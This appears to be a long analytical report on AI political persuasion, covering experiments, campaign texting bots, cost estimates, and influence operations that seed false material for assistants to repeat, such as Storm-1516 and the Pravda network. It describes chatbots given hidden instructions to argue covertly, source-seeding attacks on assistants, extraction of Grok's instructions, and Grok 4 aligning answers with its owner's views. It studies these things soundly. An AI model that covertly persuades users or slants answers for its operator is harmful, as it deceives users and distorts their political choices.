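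The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but gained signatures mostly from people who did. An AI that mobilised one side's sympathisers could therefore affect a campaign without changing anybody's opinion, and a survey of attitudes would not detect this effect.

The result was similar for donations. In the last of the expert experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent seven years raising money for. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI group nor the canvasser group gave detectably more than the control group. Giving a few pence or a signature is very different from voting, and no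 one has yet shown that a persuasive conversation changes how people vote.

### Persuasion by phone

Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed chat. The main exception is *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), for which researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities had an AI phone about 4,300 Americans and argue with them about spending on defence or on aid to the poor. The Russian newspaper Век reported that the calls lasted two to three minutes and that GPT-4o supplied the words for 14 synthetic voices (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026). People knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

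Opinions moved towards the AI's side on average, and whether the voice sounded male or female made no overall difference. Female voices did somewhat worse when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes, but this result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis. Since every call used a voice, the experiment can't show whether speech is more or less persuasive than text. If the number of claims matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues think, speech should be less persuasive, because listening to 294 words takes longer than reading them.

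### Attention, consent and topic

The experiments guaranteed attention because participants had set time aside for a paid survey. In the contest with human experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this level of attention would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere. Voters also hear from the other side during a campaign, whereas participants in these studies heard only from the AI.

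Participants had also agreed to talk to the AI, and according to Nature Asia, those in the election experiments knew it would try to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most such research relies on enforced exposure and leaves aside whether people think it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through an AI. People who know what the AI is trying to do may be on their guard, as the warnings suggest, so the experiments may understate how well hidden persuasion works on those it reaches. But the results also leave out people who would have hung up or closed the window, so they may overstate the average effect on everyone a campaign contacts.

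The most important difference between an assigned conversation and ordinary use may be who chooses the topic. In an assigned conversation, the AI brings up an issue such as the minimum wage in its first message and sticks to it until the end. People using an assistant at home decide what to talk about, and they seldom choose politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue covertly, and only when its topic came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

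## How far AI moves opinion in everyday use

Over eight weeks of ordinary use, a chatbot that secretly argued against people's views on an economic policy shifted those views about a tenth as much as a single open attempt at persuasion did. This is the best evidence so far on how much an AI assistant might shift opinion when users choose the topics. A small shift can still matter if it affects enough people, and the companies behind the most popular assistants have far more users than a campaign can get to talk with it. When campaigns used AI to text American voters in 2026, only one or two people in a hundred replied.

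### The eight-week experiment

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of one economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds about that policy.

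On a policy question with two possible answers, the covert arguments' effect of 0.034 standard deviations (SD) was equivalent to 1 percentage point. The open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD was equivalent to 21 points.

The covert effect is small and could be zero. Assuming three equal groups of about 1,050 people and a correlation of 0.8 between people's first and last answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.09 SD. Even the top of that range is only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation, so it is safe to conclude that covert argument did much less, though "a tenth as far" is only a rough figure.

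### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The experiment would show an average of 0.034 SD if one person in eleven had the equivalent of a full persuasive conversation and the rest never discussed the policy. It would show the same average if everyone read a few weak arguments in passing. It is therefore unclear from the average whether the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue or had many chances but little effect.

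Normal use of assistants suggests that chances to influence opinion were rare. Someone who has five conversations a day with an assistant has 280 in eight weeks. If half a percent were political, as among American users of Claude, that would be one or two conversations. At the 3.3% found in the WildChat collection, it would be about nine. A single economic policy would come up in only a few of those, and for many people in none.

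Secrecy is a less likely explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9 points out of 100 among people who knew in advance that it would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than among people who had no such notice. When the AI had to argue without facts, its effect shrank by about 7 points. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that argued about immigration was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested did make people harder to persuade, but the covert chatbot's users had no warning, which should have made it more persuasive.

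Timing probably explains some of the gap. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a covert argument made in the second week. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, as in earlier experiments, the remaining effect would still be about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect.

The experiment covered one policy, one chatbot and one country. An assistant with a general political lean would have a chance to influence users whenever any political subject came up. The chatbot also never raised the policy on its own. A provider could make its assistant do so, but users would be more likely to notice. Some participants may also have taken their political questions to the assistant they already used instead of the experiment's chatbot.

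The result also provides little evidence about people who ask an assistant to help them make a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked a free e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI agent. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. When the agent promoted sponsored books and hid its intent, 41% of people chose one, compared with 56% when it labelled them as sponsored.

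Most voters care more about who governs them than about which free book they choose, but for some offices they know just as little about their options. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a voter who faced 61 candidates for governor and uploaded the ballot to Claude. That voter's situation is more like the book experiment than Kalla's.

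### Slant that nobody asked for

An assistant's answers can lean one way without any instruction to persuade. University of Washington researchers tested the effect of such a lean on 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants talked freely with ordinary ChatGPT, or with versions the researchers had made liberal or conservative. They discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and decided how to divide a city's budget. Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own. The researchers had picked subjects on which few people have firm views, so the same lean would probably change opinions less on abortion or gun control.

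The slant in that experiment was deliberate. A study of AI-written history in the journal *PNAS Nexus* tested something closer to accidental slant. People read about two episodes of American protest, including the Seattle general strike of 1919, in either a Wikipedia text or a summary that an AI had written without political instructions. Readers of the AI summary expressed somewhat more liberal opinions. Because Wikipedia may also be slanted, this difference doesn't show how far the AI was from neutral.

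The political lean of an answer depends on the product. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 conversations with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity, then asked about a topic such as abortion, Catalan independence or climate change. The assistants behaved very differently on contested topics, and Grok was the most accommodating to climate sceptics. An assistant's political position could also change between versions. Users can't see these changes, and people who use only one assistant can't compare its answers with another's.

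How far AI moves opinion also depends on the user. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, with the memory feature on and then off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that the answer depends on who is asking. If an assistant leans towards the side each user already favours, the shifts in opinion would largely cancel out in the average but could still push the two sides further apart.

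An AI's default advice can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most people asked about their own household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but their understanding of economics stayed much the same. An assistant that gives millions of households the same cautious advice could reduce consumer spending without anyone intending it, and a survey of opinions about the economy would miss the effect.

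### Campaigns that text voters with AI

A campaign that wants to use AI to persuade voters one at a time has to get them to reply. Some American campaigns tried this by text message in 2026. A person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the recipient answers (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, one company selling this service, tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026.

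One client was an outside group, Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied. Taylor won by too wide a margin for those conversations to explain the result.

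Other attempts had similar response rates. The 1.7% in the table comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, as quoted in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026).

| Attempt | What counted as a response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin, 2026 | A reply from a voter | About 0.9% of people |
| Vector Political, a texting company, 2026 | A conversation | 0.8% to 1.2% of messages |
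| One midterm campaign, 2026 | A reply from a voter | 1.7% of people |
| Chen and colleagues, Facebook ad offering $1 | At least two statements to the chatbot | About 0.9% of people who saw the ad |

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political gave a higher figure, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the company had sent 2.5 million messages and had only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. Both could be true if it texted each person several times. The company also sells the service, so it has a reason to quote the higher number.

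Few replies lead to a conversation that could change someone's mind. Santalucia told Javaid that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. At a response rate of 1.7%, that is 2 or 3 of every 1,000 people contacted. These people are probably unusual, since some will already support the candidate and others will have replied to complain.

Besides trying to persuade voters, campaigns use these bots to record what each voter cares about, which helps them plan later messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI texting despite being "personally pretty against AI", and told CBS News that the appeal was making people feel heard. A campaign could therefore find the service worth buying even if it never changed a vote.

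### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one person with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a video ad. The calculation is simple:

*cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded*

In one survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure for both the chatbot and the video.

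The researchers then recruited people to talk to a chatbot. An ordinary advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the AI. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid studies, cost $2.39 per conversation. Dividing these costs per conversation by 0.05 gives between $48 and $74.

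For video, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. Viewers at home pay less attention than people in a paid study, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive outside the study. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives an estimated cost of $100 per person persuaded.

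They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Video ad | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for ads, 100% for chatbots (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | About $7 | About $340 to $530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | About $4,800 to $7,400 |

Reducing the experimental effects of chatbots and ads by the same proportion may underestimate the chatbot's effect in real life. Someone who chooses to type replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube ad to end. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people they recruited through Meta engaged less than those in the survey experiments, so the chatbot is unlikely to keep 100% of its experimental effect. A conversation cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as an ad view, so it has to be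 that many times as effective in real life to be worth buying.

Also, "persuaded" means only that a person came to support a tuition policy. Chen and colleagues convert this into votes, but someone can change their mind about tuition without changing their vote.

Chatbots were also harder to scale up. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and if all of them had taken part, 5,500 would have been persuaded. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million people, about half of US adults, would have persuaded an estimated 57,000.

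A company that already runs a popular assistant has none of these recruitment costs, so biasing the assistant's answers would cost it little unless someone found out.

### Reach multiplied by shift

The table shows reach multiplied by opinion shift for a campaign's texting bot and for a popular assistant. In the first and third rows, every input except the 1.7% response rate is an assumption, chosen to show how the result depends on reach and shift.

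| Case | Share of voters reached | Shift among them (percentage points) | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign bot, counting everyone who replies | 1.7% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Campaign bot, counting only long exchanges | About 0.26% | 10 | About 0.03 |
| Default assistant, counting all its users | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Default assistant, counting only people who ask about the election | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |

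An assistant that moves each user a tenth as far as the campaign bot still moves the electorate almost twice as much, because it reaches far more voters. In a state with 3 million voters, the bot's 0.17 points is about 5,100 people and the assistant's 0.30 points is 9,000.

The assumptions in the third row are plausible. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, so one assistant could reach 30% of voters. The 1-point shift matches Kalla's estimate, which is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never mentioned the policy. The right multiplier is therefore the share of voters who use the assistant, not the much smaller share who ask it about politics. The last row is more cautious and assumes that a slant affects only people who look for election information.

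Both estimates are uncertain. People shift by roughly 10 points immediately after a conversation they were paid to have, and a voter who answers a text message between errands would probably shift less. Kalla found a shift of 1 point, but the true effect could be zero.

Even so, the comparison suggests that the companies that set an assistant's default answers could have more influence than the campaigns that buy persuasive bots. Both parties can hire a texting company, and their efforts will partly offset each other. Opponents can't counter a slant inside ChatGPT or Gemini in the same way, because they aren't part of the conversation and may not know about it.

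People who write the sources that assistants use have some influence too. At an event, practitioners who monitored chatbots during California's primary told Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, that local non-profit newsrooms strongly influenced the answers. Chatbots also relied on Ballotpedia and public Facebook posts. They constantly cited the official page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom the practitioners tracked had submitted a statement. Supplying accurate information to such pages is ordinary campaigning, and it may reach more people than a texting bot. In polling shared at the same event, 62% of voters said they would use Google search, where AI summaries appear above the results. If all of them saw a summary about the race, a shift of less than 0.3 points among them would be enough to match the 0.17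 in the table's first row.

### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Two writers have argued that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to real politics. One of them, Tadepalli, looked for signs of it in the 2026 midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it Republican. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Few voters answered texting bots, and most foreign operations that used ChatGPT attracted little attention.

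Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Both essays are right about campaigns and anyone else who has to seek out an audience. The response rates support them, and so does Kalla's experiment, which came out later. If conversations with AI were moving most voters by 10 points, someone would probably have noticed by now.

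The election results are much weaker evidence about private conversations. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't question them, so the ads' failure doesn't show what happens when people question an assistant. The Republicans' spending on ads is also no reason to expect that assistants favoured Republicans.

Another problem with the comparison is that it would reveal only persuasion that came too late for the final polls, since anyone persuaded in August would already have given pollsters their new preference in October. A polling error of four points is also more than ten times the largest shift in the table above, so an effect of 0.3 points could have been present in every race without being noticeable in the results.

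Campaigns would struggle to measure their own effect, even with a randomized experiment. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of the 1.1 million people on its list, then asked everyone on it how they voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.17 percentage points, it would have needed about 1.4 million people in each half, all of whom answered.

Covert persuasion is easier to study when it happens in public. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI accounts that debated Reddit users without revealing that they were AI, in a field experiment that ended early. Other researchers could read the arguments afterwards, which they couldn't do if a provider ran the same experiment inside its own assistant.

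Tadepalli's essay is about AI that argues with people directly. It also deliberately excludes cases where an AI controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. A slanted default assistant falls somewhere between the two, because it talks to people directly but gets its influence from being where they already go for answers.

### Whether small effects add up

A shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks might grow if the arguments continued for a year, by an amount that depends on how quickly the effect of each argument fades. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested kept about 40% of their effect after a month and about 15% after five to ten months.

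Suppose the effects of covert arguments fade at the same rate, and each month's effect adds to what remains from earlier months. A monthly effect of 0.024 SD would then produce Kalla's result, because 0.024 plus 40% of 0.024 is about 0.034. After a year, the total would be about 0.07 SD, made up of the latest month's full effect, 40% of the previous month's and 15% of each of the ten before that. This is double Kalla's estimate, but only a fifth of the immediate effect of one open conversation.

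People might also stop responding to an argument they have seen several times, which would make the total smaller. Chen and colleagues, however, think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. Arguments in the twelfth month would then be more effective than those in the first.

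## Influence operations that reached people through AI assistants

AI assistants have repeated false claims from Russian influence operations, and staff at one AI company have changed its assistant's political instructions without telling users. But nobody has shown that any of the resulting answers changed users' minds. The only direct evidence that ordinary users saw such answers comes from Grok, which replies in public on X.

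Reports of these cases often fail to distinguish three claims: that an AI assistant repeated the operation's message, that users saw the answer, and that they believed it. Anyone can test the first claim by asking the assistant a question. Testing the second requires the provider's records or a reply posted publicly. Testing the third requires comparing people who got the answer with similar people who didn't.

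Most known cases involve source seeding, which means publishing material for AI systems to pick up. This may be the most common method, or just the easiest to find, because the published pages stay public.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. The man falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at the San Antonio school where Talarico had taught. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that the videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, a count the threat intelligence company Alethea gave the *New York Times*.

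The next day, the real former pupil told fact-checkers that he was not the man on screen, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026). Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, concluded with high confidence that the videos came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and that they were very likely deepfakes. In 2024, Storm-1516 had circulated a similar accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University says that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared Storm-1516's earlier ones.

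On the morning of 21 October, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above search results) repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the allegation.

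The question was harder than it looks because an answer could truthfully report that a video of the accusation was circulating and still mislead by leaving out that the accuser was fake.

On the first day, most of the online material about the allegation probably came from people spreading it. Researchers call such a topic a data void: little reliable material exists yet, so false material fills AI assistants' answers. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted AI systems or benefited from them by accident.

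In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, but examining the video would probably not have helped their assistants much. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, ran on popular chatbots between February and August. Most of the chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

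The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that the AI answers helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. It gives no figures for this, and a rough calculation suggests the opposite. Nationally, 8% of people used chatbots to look up the midterms. If the same share of voters in a state with 10 million voters each asked one election question during the last 30 days, that would be about 27,000 questions a day. If one in ten were about this candidate's past, about 2,700 people a day could get the false answer, compared with 850,000 views of the videos.

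The real number could be much higher, because people look up shocking rumours, and far more people read AI Overviews than use chatbots. A video view can mean a second of scrolling past, so someone who doubts the rumour, checks it with an assistant and gets confirmation might be more affected than many viewers. Only Google and Microsoft know how many people got that confirmation.

X removed the first posts and suspended the users who had shared them, though copies with hundreds of shares were still online a week later. Google and Microsoft could likewise correct later answers, but people who had already read a false answer might not see the correction.

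It is also unclear how often this happens. The same network probably made a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, that misused the name and photographs of a former intern. There appears to be no published test of whether AI tools repeated that newscast. Cases in which an assistant ignored or debunked a fake attract less attention, so the Talarico case can't show how likely such a video is to end up in AI answers.

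### The dispute over the Pravda network

Storm-1516 may have got into AI answers by luck, but some researchers believe that the Pravda network, another Russian operation, is trying to get into them. The network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

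The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. In February 2025, the group argued that the articles were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

A month later, NewsGuard tested whether it was working. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test in April and found a rate of 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids*, 2025).

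| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to Pravda sites but different rates of chatbots accepting the false claims. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in the questions and scoring. NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A third of its answers therefore came from prompts that few ordinary users would write. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot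 repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and did not distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second objection seems too strong, because NewsGuard counted debunks separately, at 48% of answers. Chatbots also failed on plain questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a scene Storm-1516 had staged for a video, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited Pravda articles.

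The 5% figure also comes from a small sample. Except in Gemini's case, the answers to a repeated prompt differed only 3% or 4% of the time, so asking eight times added little information. The study is closer to 52 observations (13 prompts for each of four chatbots) than to 416. About two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, while nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. How often an assistant links to propaganda therefore doesn't show how often it supports false claims.

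Alyukov and colleagues then looked at which prompts produced links to Pravda. Three prompts were about widely debunked claims, and the other ten were about obscure details, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from the obscure prompts. If the links had been spread evenly across all the prompts, about eight would have come from the three on debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because nothing better exists on those obscure topics, and that successful grooming would have affected answers more broadly.

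Their result shows that data voids matter, but it does not rule out deliberate seeding. A network that publishes millions of articles would succeed most on topics nobody else covers, so the pattern fits both explanations. An operator can also create a data void by inventing an event, because no reliable source will have written about it until a fact-checker does, as happened with the Talarico video. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

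The dispute is partly about two questions, what the operators intended and whether it worked. The evidence of intent is circumstantial, mainly the huge output, the tiny readership and a talk in Moscow in January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces Russian propaganda. Dougan told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but he was not describing a plan by TigerWeb. The network might be aimed at search engines, or might exist mostly to impress its funders, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Lawfare nevertheless classes Pravda as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems and treats Storm-1516's appearance in AI answers as an unintended consequence.

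Neither test shows whether Pravda's articles changed what models learned in training. Both used live chatbots, most of which could search the web, and a link shows only that the chatbot retrieved a page. This matters because stopping an assistant from retrieving a site can take a provider only hours, but removing what a model has already learned is difficult. Even if providers blocked the Pravda sites, their content could still reach assistants through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda links among the citations on Wikipedia, which assistants rely on heavily.

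### What newer tests found

Chatbots gave false answers twice as often in NewsGuard's monthly test in August 2025 as they had in August 2024. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to companies giving chatbots access to the web and making them less likely to decline to answer. Answering more often gives a chatbot more chances both to repeat false claims and to debunk them.

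Chatbots have done better in more recent testing. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard picked 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. It asked the six most used chatbots in the United States two questions about each story. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

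NPR also ran the questions through search engines, which most earlier tests had not done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. Ordinary search results failed to challenge the story more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above the results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. People who switch from search links to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda than before, but those who read only the summaries may see more.

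Other recent reports sound more alarming partly because they count something else. In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of AI answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure appears to be based on the sources cited, and an assistant might cite a state outlet only to report a government's position or rebut it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) also concerns citations.

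NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Assistants can also give very different answers about the same false story. NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, and ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked about a petition to impeach the president, Copilot repeated the false number from AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

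Google told NPR that questions like these are rare and don't represent normal use. That is probably true on most days, but it matters less in the hours after a smear appears, when many people may ask the same question. NPR ran its test in mid-July on stories that had first appeared since December, so many were months old, whereas NewsGuard tested the Talarico story within a day. Assistants with a high average score on older stories may therefore still be unreliable on new ones.

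The Brennan Center's results fit this explanation, because the chatbots it tested consistently rejected well-known conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. The explanation also fits a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are less accurate where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But publishing reliable information doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own articles on the claims.

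A false answer from an AI assistant is not in itself evidence of an influence operation, because assistants make errors even when nobody has planted false information. For example, Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found AI answers about when, where and how to vote accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

### Candidates who want to appear in the answers

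Campaigns also publish material for AI systems to find, and this is legal. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, which shows candidates the answers voters get about them from chatbots. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, built CampSight. The group's chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, said that chatbots often had no information about a local race and sometimes responded that the office wasn't real.

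One candidate for the board that runs public transport in the Denver area had this problem. He got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents because he wanted the site to list the race at all. His opponents presumably benefited as much as he did. He filled a data void with accurate information, which is more or less what Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

Other campaigns want to improve how they appear in AI answers. Tim Chambers of the political consultancy Dewey Square said that candidates increasingly ask how to do this. He advises them to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. This resembles the work that companies have done for years to rank well in search engines. It becomes an influence operation when the material hides who is behind it. A Reddit post by a campaign worker pretending to be a neighbour would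 count even if everything in it is true, while a campaign website that is open about its purpose would not.

An assistant may combine material from a candidate's own page with independent reporting in one paragraph, so a voter who doesn't check the links might read a campaign's claim as a neutral summary.

Haines thinks candidates have an immense amount of control over these answers. He knows the subject well, but he also leads the team that built the product. No published experiment appears to have randomly chosen some candidates to improve their online profiles and then compared what chatbots said about them with what they said about the other candidates. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, since researchers could read the answers without access to any voter's conversations.

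### Governments that pay for influence

At least one government has paid a contractor to influence AI answers. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act for work on behalf of Israel. The services in its filing included websites and content intended to affect how "GPT conversations" were framed. Much of the $6 million contract covered social media content for young Americans, so the chatbot work accounted for only part of that sum.

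The filing is good evidence that a government paid for an attempt to change AI assistants' answers, but it does not show that any answers changed. The work is less hidden than the Pravda network, because American law requires foreign agents to register and label what they distribute. But an assistant can leave out that label when it summarises a page, and few people who ask a chatbot about Gaza will have searched the Justice Department's register.

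Other governments may have similar contracts in countries that don't require contractors to disclose them. The United States may therefore appear to have more paid seeding than other countries only because it requires disclosure.

An operation can also place its material in news outlets that AI systems are likely to treat as reliable. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected. The operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets, which an assistant would have much less reason to doubt than a Pravda site. OpenAI's account covers how the operators used ChatGPT to write the stories, but not whether any assistant later repeated them.

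### Changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest known cases of people inside a provider changing an assistant's political instructions happened in 2025 and involved Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI).

In February, users got Grok to reveal its standing instructions, which included one to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that the company had removed it.

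On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. The next day, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

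The third case, in July, came from an official change. xAI had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and it then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, the company said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. That week, users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI later explained that the model had inferred it should align with the company, and changed the instructions again.

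These accounts come mostly from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a single employee or a technical fault. Outsiders could see the replies and, in February, the line itself, but could not check who had made each change or why. Some of the incidents may not have been attempts at influence. The February line looks like an attempt because it protected two named people, but the July posts damaged the company and were probably an accident.

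Users noticed the change in May because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a relevant, confident answer and had little reason to suspect anything. Grok's public replies also helped, because thousands of people could compare what it had told others. If an assistant had given the same answers in private, each user would have seen only one odd conversation.

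### Slant that a state requires

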